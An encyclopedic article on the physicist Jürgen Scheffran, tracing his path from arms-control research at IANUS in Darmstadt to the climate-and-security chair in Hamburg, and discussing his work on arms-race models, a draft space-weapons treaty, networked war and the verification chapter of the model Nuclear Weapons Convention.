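# Jürgen Scheffran: from arms-control physics to climate-security research

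## Career from physics in Marburg to geography in Hamburg

Jürgen Scheffran is a German physicist who began in arms control, which concerns agreed limits on the development, testing, possession or use of weapons. In 2009 he became professor of climate change and security in the geography department of the University of Hamburg. Physicists often work on either weapons policy or climate, but it is unusual to work at length on both, and more unusual to study climate as a geographer who asks whether a warmer world will be more violent. Scheffran moved from one field to the other over some fifteen years but kept working on arms control, and in 2018 he was still publishing on how to verify a world without nuclear weapons.

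### Marburg and Darmstadt

Scheffran studied physics at the University of Marburg from 1976 to 1983. His diploma thesis dealt with the complexity and stability of "macrosystems", large systems of many interacting parts, according to *Prof. Dr. Jürgen Scheffran*, a curriculum vitae published by his employer, the University of Hamburg. He turned to arms control in 1984, when the Volkswagen Foundation, a research funder legally separate from the car maker, gave him the first of several grants for it. The foundation also funded a project on arms control in outer space that ran until 1989. That year he completed his doctorate at Marburg with a thesis on modelling conflict and international security.

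Scheffran began working in Darmstadt in 1988, a year before he received his doctorate, according to the university's CV. Some shorter biographies, such as *Prof. Dr. Jürgen Scheffran* from CLISEC, the research group he later led in Hamburg, put the Darmstadt years after the doctorate, but the CV is more complete and more reliable on dates.

The job was at IANUS, the interdisciplinary research group on science, technology and security at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Four professors started it: the physicist Kankeleit, the biologist Nixdorff, the economist Ipsen and the mathematician Krabs. TU Darmstadt's *History of IANUS* traces the group to the peace movement of the 1980s. It began as a research project funded by the Volkswagen Foundation and became a central institution of the university in the early 1990s. IANUS's annual magazine, *Science, Technology, Peace* (2016), dates the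 founding to 1988, so Scheffran was there from the first year. The acronym was deliberately chosen to match the name of the two-faced Roman god. Much of the group's work concerned dual use, meaning that the same research or technology can serve civilian and military ends.

IANUS was unusual in its time less for its subject than for its declared purpose. Lederer, Nordmann and Reuter (2018), in *IANUS im FiF und darüber hinaus*, call its founding a breach of taboo. In the 1980s even a technical university held that research should be free of values, but IANUS openly put its work in the service of peace while keeping to the quality standards of natural science. The essay draws on the sociologist Max Weber to describe a more neutral course, in which a scientist gives only conditional advice (if you want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, this reactor design would help) and leaves the choice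 of aim to somebody else. IANUS mostly declined to work that way, partly for a practical reason. The same nuclear power station can meet the strictest safety standards in Germany and be an international hazard in a country wrecked by civil war, so a physicist who ignores politics will misjudge its safety.

The group met for two hours every week to argue about methods, discuss talks and turn vague worries into fundable research questions. Lederer and colleagues credit those meetings with an unusual number of later professorships, including Scheffran's. They were writing as Darmstadt insiders in a commemorative volume, so their claim calls for some caution, but the group's alumni do include Alexander Glaser at Princeton and Martin Kalinowski at the organisation in Vienna that prepares for the nuclear test ban treaty.

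Until 1993, Scheffran was a research associate formally attached to the university's institute of nuclear physics. The Volkswagen Foundation funded his work on weapons technologies and on the control of delivery systems, the missiles and other vehicles that carry warheads. The project's title combined the terms "complexity" and "stability", the same pair as in his diploma thesis. From 1990 to 1992, the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of academic research, supported a further project on steering the dynamics of armament. From 1993 to 1999, he held an assistant's post shared between IANUS and the mathematics department. In 2000, he and IANUS jointly received the Göttingen Peace Prize.

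### The turn towards energy and climate

The first sign of Scheffran's later career came in 1991, when he worked as a consultant to the United Nations Department for Disarmament Affairs on converting military resources to environmental protection. In 1993 the state of Hesse, where Darmstadt is located, began funding a six-year project to model conflict and cooperation in environmental and security policy together.

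A smaller IANUS project in 1994 and 1995 shows the link between the two fields most clearly. Hesse's ministry of science funded it, and its title translates as "Global security and sustainable development as criteria for technology assessment, using the example of energy systems". IANUS had always examined whether civilian technologies could be turned into weapons. That question applied naturally to energy, since a reactor that makes electricity can also make plutonium. The new project added a second test, whether a way of producing energy was compatible with sustainable development. A researcher who applies both tests to nuclear power can easily go on to apply them to coal, oil and biofuels, and then to study the climate.

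Scheffran also applied the mathematics he had used on disarmament to climate policy. In 1997 he, Krabs and a third author published a paper that applied control theory (the mathematics of steering a system towards a target) and game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) to the costs and security of disarmament. In 2000 Scheffran and a co-author, Pickl, used the same two tools to study joint implementation, a climate policy scheme under which one country earns credit for cutting emissions in another. A year later Ipsen, the economist among the founders of IANUS, was a co-author with Scheffran on cooperation in global climate policy. In both disarmament and climate policy, each state bears the burden of its own restraint, and the benefit it receives depends on whether other states also hold back.

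IANUS as a whole did not move in this direction. Lederer and colleagues criticize the group for assuming for too long that peace research in the natural sciences is about weapon systems, with its physicists studying plutonium and its biologists and chemists studying dual-use agents. Scheffran's projects from the 1990s are a partial exception. He also helped run a 1996 workshop on peace through sustainable development and three workshops in Darmstadt, from 1998 to 2000, on biodiversity as a field of conflict.

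Scheffran spent a year in the mathematics department at Hamburg, working on a federally funded project about power and coalitions among states. In 2001 he joined the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, where he worked until 2004 in departments for global change and social systems and for integrated systems analysis. It was the first employer in his career that focused mainly on climate. In 2002 he travelled to New Delhi as a member of the German delegation to COP8, the eighth conference of the parties to the United Nations climate convention. He also contributed to a study for the Federal Environment Agency on Article 2 of that convention, which commits states to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate.

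But Scheffran kept working on arms control after 2001. Throughout his Potsdam years he took part in Moving Beyond Missile Defense, a project funded by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Berghof Foundation. The meetings he helped to organise, which the University of Hamburg lists, covered both arms control and the environment. In December 2003, for example, a conference on missile defence closed in Shanghai on the 2nd, a workshop on computer models of populations, economies and the environment opened in Vienna on the 4th, and a conference on waste, energy and climate began in Potsdam on the 11th. That year he was also a visiting professor at the University of Paris (Panthéon-Sorbonne).

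### Illinois

Scheffran's next post looks, on paper, like a return to his old field. From 2004 to 2009 he was a senior research scientist at the Program in Arms Control, Disarmament and International Security (ACDIS), a research and teaching programme at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. A grant from the MacArthur Foundation, a private American foundation, supported his position. The foundation also funded the ACDIS project he worked on until 2008, which aimed to strengthen the scientific and technical advice available to policymakers on peace and security.

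Within two years, Scheffran was also working on energy. ACDIS held a seminar series on energy security and sustainability in spring 2006. That year he also became adjunct associate professor in the departments of political science and atmospheric sciences, and began to coordinate the university's renewable energy initiative. AGCI's *Jurgen Scheffran*, a profile from this period, describes him as leading a project on renewable energy and land use and pressing for a bioenergy research centre. The centre was established, and from 2007 he was its assistant director for education.

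Bioenergy is fuel, heat or power from plants, and Illinois, a maize-growing state, had a direct interest in it. The US Department of Energy funded work on how to meet demand for biofuels, and the Energy Biosciences Institute funded work on their economic and environmental effects. Scheffran also sat on the biofuels working group of the state's lieutenant governor, Pat Quinn. He approached the subject as a security researcher, since crops grown for fuel compete with food for land and water, which people fight over. He helped to organise workshops in 2008 and 2009 with "biofuels and human security" in their titles, and the second compared Brazil with southern Africa. Meanwhile, he worked with political scientists and geographers on ConflictSpace, a project that analysed how wars spread across space and through the ties between states.

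Scheffran was still working on arms control, energy and climate at the same time shortly before he became a professor of climate security. The publication list in the English edition of the University of Hamburg's *Prof. Dr. Jürgen Scheffran* includes 2008 articles on climate change and security, a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, the limits of biofuels and the Illinois bioenergy centre. In June 2009, two months before he started the professorship, he and Gopalaswamy called for a ban on missile tests.

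### The Hamburg chair and CLISEC

The Hamburg post existed because climate had become a security topic. In *Academia takes on 'Climate change and Security'*, an April 2009 Climate Diplomacy interview, Scheffran dated the change in the American debate to 2007, when the UN Security Council first discussed climate and a panel of retired American admirals and generals called climate change a "threat multiplier" in fragile regions. The interviewer described the Hamburg chair as the first of its kind in Germany.

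Scheffran argued for joining the two fields because they have different methods and different ideas of what a solution looks like, and each can supply what the other lacks. But he warned that if governments treat climate change mainly as a threat to national security, they will come to see armed force as a suitable answer to it. He also cautioned researchers against assuming that warming leads directly to war, citing the idea of "water wars", since states had concluded more agreements over water than they had fought conflicts over it. The research he proposed resembles arms control in studying how a process escalates and where it can be stopped. It would identify the conditions under which a changing climate leads to violence or to cooperation, and the points at which policy could still change the outcome.

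He started his professorship in Hamburg in August 2009. The university's CV lists it as a professorship of climate change and security, but the heading of the same page and most later profiles use "Integrative Geography". The CV lists only one Hamburg professorship, so both titles appear to refer to the same job.

The chair came with a research group called Climate Change and Security (CLISEC), which is based in the university's Institute of Geography and is part of a much larger climate consortium. Its core funding came from the German Research Foundation through the "clusters of excellence", large multi-department programmes for which German universities compete. The first cluster, CliSAP, funded the group from 2009 to 2018, and a successor, CLICCS, took over in 2019. Individual projects had other sponsors. The National Geographic Society paid for research on oil, conflict and climate in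 north-west Kenya, the European Commission for an assessment of climate engineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), and the German Academic Exchange Service for a study of flood risk in Hong Kong.

Scheffran led the group, which held its first large conference, on climate change, social stress and violent conflict, three months after he arrived. He was on the board of the university's earth-system research centre from 2013 to 2016 and became managing director of the Institute of Geography in 2017. He also kept ties to his earlier field as an associate member of Hamburg's Center for Science and Peace Research and, according to IFSH's *Prof. Dr. Jürgen Scheffran*, as a non-resident fellow of that institute, which works on peace research and security policy.

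### Advice to parliament and government

Scheffran's advisory work shifted in the same direction, but later. The German parliament's office for technology assessment commissions studies on how new technologies may affect society. In 1993 and 1994, Scheffran contributed to a preliminary report for the office on research and technology with military relevance, in effect a dual-use question. In 2002 he wrote a study for it on arms control in space. That same year, he represented another branch of the German state as a member of the delegation to the climate talks in New Delhi.

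Parliament had once consulted Scheffran about military technology, but after he moved to Hamburg the requests he took on were mostly about the climate. He contributed to a 2012 study for the Federal Environment Agency on how to regulate and assess climate engineering, and reviewed drafts of the fifth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that summarizes climate science. In October 2018 he spoke in the German parliament about climate change and social instability. On 2 October 2019, CLISEC announced that he was taking part in the federal government's expert commission on the causes of forced migration.

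### Emeritus status

Scheffran has since retired from the chair, though the date is uncertain. On 1 April 2023 the University of Hamburg (2023) announced that he would spend the summer semester as a fellow of its humanities centre, working on limits, crises and conflicts in the Anthropocene, the proposed name for an age in which humans dominate the planet. The announcement called him professor and did not mention retirement. An undated University of Hamburg staff list, which gives one colleague's office hours for the winter semester of 2026/27, places him under retired and emeritus professors. He most likely retired between the announcement and that list, but he may have retired earlier, since the list still gives his title as "Professor for Integrative Geography". Toda Peace Institute's *Jürgen Scheffran* and Climate Social Science Network's *Jürgen Scheffran* both add "em." to his title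 without giving a date, and both still describe him as chair of CLISEC.

Scheffran has continued to publish and comment on research since retiring. The network's profile lists articles from 2024 on tipping points, coastal security and the regulation of smartphones. Science Media Center Germany's *Prof. Dr. Jürgen Scheffran* records that on 11 May 2026 he again gave journalists an expert view on climate variation and armed conflict. The Hamburg department now has a junior professor, Benno Fladvad, for peace research in the natural sciences with a focus on climate and security.

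## Arms races, space weapons and drones

### Richardson's equations and the doctoral thesis

Scheffran's doctoral thesis dealt with how conflicts between armed states develop, and whether they settle down or escalate. Mathematical work on that question usually starts from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who modelled arms races between the world wars. Richardson described two rival states with a pair of equations:

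dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of armament, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficient k measures how strongly the first state reacts to the second's weapons, and l measures the second state's reaction to the first's. The coefficients a and b measure how strongly expense and fatigue slow each state's arming as its own arsenal grows. The constants g and h represent grievances, which would lead each state to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

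If a and b are 1, k and l are 0.5, and g and h are 10, two states that start with no arms each arm at a rate of 10. The rate falls to 5 when each reaches a level of 10, and to zero at 20, where both stay. If k and l are 1.2 instead, each state is still arming at a rate of 14 at a level of 20, and at a rate of 30 at a level of 100, so the race speeds up. The race settles only if a times b is larger than k times l. Grievances affect the level at which a stable race settles, but not whether it is stable.

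These equations are Richardson's, and the states in them react mechanically, without pursuing a goal. Scheffran's models added security goals, costs and technical uncertainty. In his models, a government arms because it has less security than it wants, pays for each step, and does not know how well a new weapon will work. His 1997 paper with Krabs on the costs and security of disarmament belongs to the same line of work.

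A missile shield shows why the additions matter. Nobody can be sure how many warheads it would stop in a war, so its owner has reason to assume that some would get through and keeps a large arsenal, while the rival has reason to assume that the shield works and builds more missiles to get past it. This uncertainty drives an arms buildup on both sides, although the shield is defensive. How far the buildup goes depends partly on whether another missile costs less than another interceptor. But nobody can directly measure a state's reaction coefficient, so models of this kind are better at identifying the conditions for a runaway race than at predicting one.

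### The Göttingen draft treaty

Missile defence was a current issue while Scheffran worked on his thesis. In 1983 US President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to shield the American population from nuclear missiles. Scheffran edited two books on it with Dieter Engels and Ekkehard Sieker, whose titles translate as "The Front in Space" (1984) and "SDI: A Trap for Western Europe" (1986), according to *Wissenschaft für den Frieden* (2023), an issue of FIfF-Kommunikation, a German journal on computing and society.

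In July 1984 a congress of natural scientists against space weapons met in Göttingen and presented a draft treaty to limit the military use of outer space. Scheffran helped write it. Petermann, Coenen and Grünwald (2003) discuss the draft in an appendix to *Militärische Nutzung des Weltraums und Möglichkeiten der Rüstungskontrolle im Weltraum*, a report by the German parliament's technology assessment office. They draw on the study that Scheffran wrote for the office in 2002, and credit "the author" with a part in the drafting. Scheffran also prepared a new commentary on the text for a workshop in Göttingen in November 2000.

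The draft has 28 articles, and its core is a ban on anti-satellite weapons, which no treaty covered. Article 1 forbids a state to destroy, damage or disrupt another state's space objects or to change their orbits. A state that owned such weapons could still use them in a crisis, so Article 2 forbids developing, testing or stationing them in space, in the air or on the ground. Other articles prohibit using ordinary spacecraft as weapons, set a minimum distance between the most important space objects, and require states to destroy the anti-satellite systems they already have.

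Articles 6 to 8 ban weapons based in space, whatever their target. Scheffran included them because he thought the anti-satellite ban could not last without them. If one side put missile-defence weapons into orbit, its opponents would be unlikely to give up the means of shooting them down.

The next group of articles is the most outdated. Article 10 would let the parties limit the number and transmission rate of navigation satellites to keep nuclear missiles from becoming more accurate. By 2002 Scheffran conceded that the spread of the Global Positioning System might seem to have made this idea obsolete. He still defended the concern behind it, citing fears that Iraq could use position data to aim missiles at its neighbours, but he thought restricting missile tests would be the better solution. A limit on satellite navigation would now mainly affect civilians, who use the same signals as the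 military.

### How compliance would be checked

Verification means the inspections, measurements and data exchanges that show whether parties keep a treaty. The Göttingen draft relies first on "national technical means", the satellites, radars and listening posts that one state uses to observe another. The parties could hand all or part of this task to an international organisation. They would not be allowed to interfere with each other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. A standing commission would consider doubtful cases.

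Scheffran called the test ban the central demand. Advanced anti-satellite systems had not got beyond testing, and tests are usually easy to observe. The 2002 study went through the weapons type by type:

| Weapon | What observers could detect | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched missile | Tests and use, through radio signals and tracking | Some risk remains, but satellites can evade or deceive |
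| Air-launched missile | Tests, through radio signals and debris | Deployment, because the parts are small and have other uses |
| High-power laser or other beam weapon | The installation, because of its size, and heating of the target | Satellites would still need hardening |
| Space mine, a hidden explosive satellite | Tests, and the object itself on inspection | Finding one that is already hidden, especially a very small one |
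| Nuclear missile | Tests and use | The capability lasts as long as the missiles do |
| Ordinary manoeuvrable satellite | Modification or use as a weapon | Any such satellite might ram another |

Air-launched missiles are especially hard to control. Scheffran saw little chance of limiting the risk once a state had successfully tested one, because inspectors would struggle to prove that the state had deployed or dismantled the weapon, so there is a practical argument for acting before such a test.

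In *Moving Beyond Missile Defence*, Scheffran (2001) also proposed that inspectors examine payloads at launch sites, since everything put into orbit is launched by rocket. They would miss ground-based beam weapons and missiles fired from aircraft, which would need other methods. He argued that the remaining risk would be no higher than with no arms control at all. That is a modest standard, and a sceptic could reply that a treaty might lead honest states to take fewer precautions. The 2002 study partly answers this objection, since states could still harden their satellites and move them out of danger.

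Scheffran wrote that limits on research would stop a weapon at its earliest stage, but that dual use is the biggest obstacle to verifying compliance. Inspections would have to be so extensive that they would probably disrupt legitimate civilian work.

### The case for missile defence

Supporters of missile defence and space weapons argued that the United States was vulnerable to attack. Petermann and colleagues describe a 2001 report by an American commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, which found that the United States depended on space more than any other country and that hostile states had, or were acquiring, the means to attack its satellites. The commission warned of a "Space Pearl Harbor" and recommended that the country develop the means to deter and defend against such attacks, including weapons in space. American officials also argued that deterrence might fail against states such as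 North Korea, Iran and Iraq, and that missile defence would then be the only protection left.

In 2001 Scheffran replied that this policy rested on two doubtful premises: that politics cannot stop the spread of missiles and that defences can work. He wrote that none of the three countries posed a global missile threat or would in the near term. Missiles and shields both take years to develop, which left time for diplomacy. In *Raketenabwehr und Weltraumkrieg*, he added that missile defence suffered from technical flaws and cost overruns, while the US Space Command was trying to use many of the same technologies for war in space.

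His judgement of the threat has held up only in part. North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, sixteen years after his assessment. That is not the near term, but supporters of a shield can fairly say that the danger they described did arrive. His argument about space warfare does not depend on a forecast. It rests on a technical premise, shared by Petermann and colleagues, that any system able to attack intercontinental missiles can also attack satellites. A government that builds such a shield therefore also acquires an anti-satellite weapon, though it may still think the protection justifies this.

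The parliamentary office recommended something less ambitious than the Göttingen draft. In May 2002 China and Russia had proposed a ban on stationing weapons in space, but it did not cover tests or ground-based weapons. States could have developed a space weapon until it was ready for use, as long as they did not deploy it. On Scheffran's analysis, the proposal left out the part that is easiest to check. Petermann and colleagues nevertheless preferred a deployment ban with American participation to a comprehensive treaty without it. They thought the chance of getting one was extremely small, and considered even single confidence-building measures worth pursuing.

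Engels, Scheffran and Sieker returned to the subject at a Bonn symposium in 2023, forty years after Reagan's announcement. In a two-paragraph summary of their talk, they write that satellites have become indispensable to wars on Earth and that states are close to stationing weapons in space. They call for scientists to use their influence against this but propose no new treaty terms.

### Preventive arms control

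The approach behind the Göttingen draft later became known as preventive arms control, which means limiting a weapons technology before it is deployed. The term took hold in Germany around the mid-1990s, after natural scientists had studied particular weapons technologies and the parliamentary office had begun a large project on method and policy.

Petermann and colleagues give several reasons for it, most of which correspond to a term in Richardson's equations. One state's military research prompts its rivals to do the same, which is the reaction term. Modernising armed forces ties up scarce public money, which is the drag term. New military options make other states feel threatened, which can add to their grievances. The equations have no term for the office's leading concern, which is that some weapons shorten warning times or give an advantage to whoever strikes first, and so make war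 more likely in a crisis even when the number of weapons stays the same. Richardson counted quantities, but a model with security as a separate variable can at least represent this danger.

### Networked war

In 2015 Scheffran extended this thinking from single weapons to the networks that connect them with civilian life. His essay "From networked war to networked peace" appeared in *FIfF-Kommunikation* and drew on his essay about conflicts over technology, published that year in *Wissenschaft und Frieden*. By networked war he means violence that runs through a whole society, with no clear front and little distinction between soldier and civilian. The attackers of 11 September 2001 used civilian airliners against civilian targets in the middle of a city. The "war on terror" that followed made a suitcase left at a railway station look like a possible act of war.

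Technology drives this process by extending military force across the planet through satellites, missiles and cyberspace, and into very small spaces through micro-, nano- and biotechnology. Scheffran expects miniature combat robots and attacks through computers to bring war into the home and even the human body. He lists drones, robotics and "technical intelligence" among the relevant military technologies. The last term presumably refers to artificial intelligence, but he does not define it or discuss it separately.

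In the essay, he warns that people who expect spy software, drones or microrobots to make the world safer will end up threatened by them, a warning he repeated almost word for word a year later. He gives two main reasons. First, innovations spread beyond their first owners and eventually benefit all sides in the race between individuals and the state. Second, a society that depends on technical systems offers more targets, and an attacker can turn the systems themselves into weapons, as the hijackers did with the airliners.

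Both mechanisms are plausible, but they do not prove the whole claim. Scheffran offers no case in which acquiring drones made a state less safe on balance. A government could accept that its rivals will copy the technology and still conclude that it would be worse off without drones. This problem is common in arms races, and it is a better argument for an agreement between rivals than for restraint by one of them.

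The later essay, "Chain reaction out of control", in Blätter (2016), compares networked societies to nuclear reactors. When an atomic nucleus splits, it can set off further splits, and their number grows exponentially. In a bomb, this continues until the fuel is used up. A reactor holds the reaction at the critical point to get the most energy without destroying itself, but a disturbance that disables the controls can cause disaster. Scheffran argues that economies run close to a similar threshold because tight coupling and just-in-time delivery are efficient. After heavy snow in north-western Germany in November 2005, about 250,000 people had no electricity for several days, and damage reached about 100 million euros. The 2011 tsunami in Japan led to explosions at the Fukushima nuclear plant and to parts shortages that made carmakers around the world cut production.

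He contrasts such systems with rainforests and coral reefs, which are complex but stay stable because they have spare capacity and many forces that regulate one another. The lesson for design is to include spare capacity. The reactor comparison is inexact. Physicists can calculate whether a chain reaction will grow, and Richardson's rule similarly separates a stable arms race from a runaway one, but Scheffran gives no equivalent threshold for supply chains or battlefields. The comparison therefore explains how a cascade spreads but not which disturbance will start one.

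### The remedies and their difficulties

The 2015 essay proposes limiting the military use of science through preventive arms control and civil clauses (university rules that restrict research to civilian purposes). It also proposes that the public take part in decisions about technology and that regulation require developers to consider the consequences. Scheffran values protest and whistleblowing as ways to expose harmful developments.

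Arms control is harder for drones and their software than for anti-satellite weapons. A test of an anti-satellite missile sends out radio signals and scatters debris, and a powerful laser is too big to hide. A programmer can test targeting software in a simulation, copy it without leaving a trace, and install it without changing the drone's appearance. In a statement on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, the Freiburg legal scholar Voeneky (2020) says she thinks a ban on their use in war is realistic, because it would not be too hard to prove that a state had used them. A ban on development and production would be harder to enforce, though she sees a model in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which prohibits weapons development while allowing peaceful research. The convention is an imperfect model for software, because chemical production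 needs materials and plants that inspectors can check. Even proving use may be difficult, because a strike can look the same from outside whether or not a person approved the target.

Scheffran's two essays do not address these questions. He describes battlefields becoming robotic and automated, but proposes no rule on how much control a person must keep over a weapon. The articles on military artificial intelligence in the 2023 issue of FIfF-Kommunikation are all by other people, while Scheffran's contributions concern space weapons and the links between peace and climate. Another contributor, Jens Hälterlein, a researcher at Paderborn, raises a problem for remedies that rely on responsible design. Military developers have begun to adopt the language of trustworthy and human-centred AI from their critics, and he fears that such voluntary ethics could weaken the demand for a legal ban.

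Dual use is a direct problem for civil clauses. In 2015, 21 German universities had such a clause, according to another article in FIfF-Kommunikation, and 51 mostly student-led campaigns supported them. According to the same article, people need specialist knowledge to recognise arms research. A laboratory that improves image recognition for cars may also help a drone find its target, and any army can read the results once they are published. A narrow clause therefore misses much research with military uses, while a broad one would forbid a good deal of ordinary computer science. Clauses probably work best against openly military contracts and as a reason for scientists to discuss where their work might lead.

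The political climate has also turned against them. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Germany amended its constitution to allow a special fund of 100 billion euros for its armed forces. In 2023 the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said that the country had to get used to the idea that war might threaten Europe, and had to become fit for war. In 2024 Bavaria prohibited civil clauses at its public universities. Supporters of defence research argue that a country facing a real threat cannot keep its best engineers from working on its defence. Scheffran had criticised an earlier plan to spend more than 100 billion euros on new arms programmes, writing in Blätter in 2016 that it would probably fuel the spiral of violence.

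Richardson's equations help show what divides the two sides. In the runaway race from the example, both states react with a strength of 1.2. If only one of them reduces its reaction to 0.5, the race settles, as Scheffran's argument would suggest, but with the restrained state at 37.5 and its rival at 55. Whether that is safer depends on what the rival intends to do with its advantage. The equations leave this out, and Germans have judged it differently since 2022. Public participation does not settle the matter in favour of restraint either, since an elected parliament approved the special fund.

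## A draft treaty to abolish nuclear weapons

If only one side shows restraint, its rival gets ahead, so an arms treaty has to bind both sides and let each check on the other. Scheffran helped draft such a treaty, the proposed Nuclear Weapons Convention, which would ban nuclear weapons and set out how to eliminate them under verification. Governments have never negotiated on the draft, but it is detailed enough to show what the difficulties would be.

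### The drafting

In 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) met to decide whether to extend it. The NPT bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons. It also obliges its parties, including the five that had tested a bomb before 1967, to negotiate disarmament, but it sets no deadline. Also in 1995, the International Network of Engineers and Scientists Against Proliferation (INESAP), which Scheffran had co-founded in 1993, published a study on how to go beyond the NPT to a world without nuclear weapons. In July 1996 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states must pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations.

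An American group, the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy, began to draft a model treaty that year with scientists and disarmament experts, according to the Disarmament and Security Centre's *Missile Control under a Nuclear Weapons Convention*. INESAP and an international physicians' organisation took part. The drafters put themselves in the position of governments, including those that wanted to keep their weapons, Datan, Hill and colleagues recall in *Securing our Survival* (2007). The committee released the text at the United Nations on 7 April 1997, and Costa Rica submitted it there as a discussion document. Ten years later the group revised it, and Costa Rica presented the new version to an NPT meeting in Vienna as a working paper, *Model Nuclear Weapons Convention* (2007).

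Scheffran was one of the principal drafters, and his main subject was verification. He wrote a paper on it with Merav Datan in 1997, another with Martin Kalinowski and Wolfgang Liebert in 1998, and the verification chapter of the 2007 book. He drew on that chapter for an article in *Arms control verification*, a 2010 issue of *Disarmament Forum*, the journal of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR).

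### Prohibitions and phases

Costa Rica and Malaysia's *Letter dated 17 December 2007* (2008) contains the full revised text. Article I bans the development, testing, production, stockpiling, transfer, use and threat of use of nuclear weapons. The treaty defines some of these terms broadly. A "threat" includes maintaining an earlier policy that creates the impression that a state may use nuclear weapons, so a government would break the treaty just by keeping its deterrence doctrine. "Testing" includes computer simulations, which the older nuclear powers have relied on since they stopped exploding warheads underground.

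The draft would also ban bomb materials, chiefly separated plutonium and uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. Power stations could still use low-enriched uranium, but plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel would have to close. Individuals who broke the rules would be committing a crime, whatever office they held.

States would have 30 days to declare their weapons, 60 to declare weapons-usable material and 210 to declare missiles, submarines and aircraft. They would then disarm in five phases, counted from the treaty's entry into force:

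| Deadline | Main steps |
|---|---|
| 1 year | Disable all weapons, remove their targeting data and stop producing weapons material |
| 2 years | Withdraw weapons from deployment and separate warheads from missiles and aircraft |
| 5 years | Cut to 1,000 warheads each for Russia and the United States, and 100 each for China, France and the United Kingdom; destroy or convert delivery vehicles |
| 10 years | Cut to 50 and 10 warheads each; close or convert reactors that use highly enriched uranium |
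| 15 years | Destroy all remaining warheads |

Most of these numbers are in square brackets, which mark text the drafters had not settled. The order of the phases matters more than the exact dates. The first two phases lengthen the time a government would need to launch an attack. A state that lost confidence in the process then could still reverse most of what it had done. If one state asked for more time, the others could ask for a similar extension, so no state would have to disarm far ahead of a rival. The treaty would take effect only after every nuclear-armed state had ratified it, although a state could waive this condition for itself.

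### Inspectors and breaches

A new agency would enforce the treaty. It would resemble the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, with a yearly conference of all members, an elected council and a technical secretariat that employs the inspectors. Scheffran preferred a new body to an expanded International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes nuclear power and polices it.

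Any party could demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused government might get only 12 hours' notice. The council could stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, with neither the accuser nor the accused voting. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs 30 of 51 council votes to go ahead. Ola Dahlman, a specialist in monitoring that treaty, pointed out in the same issue of *Disarmament Forum* that no state had ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. The model's voting rule would make inspections harder to block, but a government would still have to be willing to accuse another.

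The draft gives a suspected state ten days to answer a query, or 48 hours if the query concerns a possible threat to use nuclear weapons. If the agency finds a breach, it can suspend the state's rights under the treaty, recommend sanctions and refer the case to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Scheffran wanted negotiators to leave the violator a way to save face. He considered force a last resort, because it might strengthen a state's motives for keeping nuclear weapons.

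This procedure is weakest against the five permanent members of the Security Council, which each have a veto and are also the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. Datan and colleagues admit that a breach by one of them would pose serious problems, and suggest restricting the veto or letting the General Assembly act instead. But all five would have to agree to any change in the UN Charter. Some people proposed giving the Security Council a few nuclear weapons of its own. Most of the drafters opposed this, partly because it would justify deterrence.

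### How inspectors would find a warhead

Scheffran's UNIDIR article describes a process that starts with declarations. Each warhead would get a tag and an entry in a central registry. Governments that feared revealing targets to an enemy could hand over encrypted data and release the key later.

Inspectors would then need to recognise a warhead without learning how to build one. Plutonium and uranium emit neutrons, which detectors can pick up through a closed container. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used radiation measurements to distinguish the three-warhead Soviet SS-20 from the single-warhead SS-25. At a dismantling plant, inspectors could compare an object with a confirmed warhead of the same type, or check it for agreed attributes such as a minimum mass of plutonium.

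Finding secret production takes other methods. Plants that separate plutonium release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect from some distance, and satellite images can show unexplained buildings. The draft also requires citizens to report violations and promises them asylum abroad if they are in danger at home. Scheffran thought this would worry a cheating government even in a closed society, but he left open whether the protection was strong enough.

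### Hidden warheads, rearmament and deterrence

These methods work best at sites that a state has declared. Scheffran cites a 2005 estimate by the US National Research Council that Russia could probably hide material for several hundred weapons, China for one or two dozen, and Israel, India and Pakistan for at most one or two weapons each. In 1996 the United States could not account for 2.8 tonnes of its own weapon-grade plutonium. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so that amount would be enough for 350. Poor records and production losses can cause such a gap without anyone hiding plutonium, but inspectors could not easily tell the difference.

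Scheffran replies that verification is a matter of degree. It is adequate if governments can tolerate the remaining uncertainty, and that depends on how much they trust each other. Early in his presidency, Ronald Reagan demanded perfect certainty that the other side was complying, and disarmament stalled because no inspections could meet that standard. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, Reagan accepted a lower standard and signed a treaty. Scheffran also quotes the physicist Steve Fetter, who wrote that verification "could be good enough" to make the remaining doubts tolerable in a more open and trusting world.

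This is a reasonable account of how governments judge treaties, but the example comes from a time when both sides still had thousands of warheads. A few hidden ones would have made little difference then but could be decisive in a disarmed world. Scheffran acknowledges this and concludes that abolition would need stricter verification than any earlier treaty. He adds that a newly built illegal weapon would be untested and hard to deliver, but this is less reassuring about an old warhead kept back from an existing arsenal, because its design would already have passed its tests.

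Even if every warhead were gone, states could still rearm rapidly ("breakout"). The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1997 that the nuclear powers and other advanced states could build new weapons within months or a few years. The model is meant to lengthen that time by placing plutonium and enriched uranium under "preventive controls". Some stores, for example, would open only if the owner and either the agency or another state authorised it. Scheffran argues that a violator would gain only a temporary advantage, since others would rebuild their arsenals too. But his argument relies on a form of deterrence, and a government that expected its rivals to rearm would have a reason to do so first.

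Datan and colleagues compare the risk of breakout with today's danger that nuclear-armed states could use their weapons, deliberately or by accident. This is the right comparison, though nobody can reliably quantify either risk.

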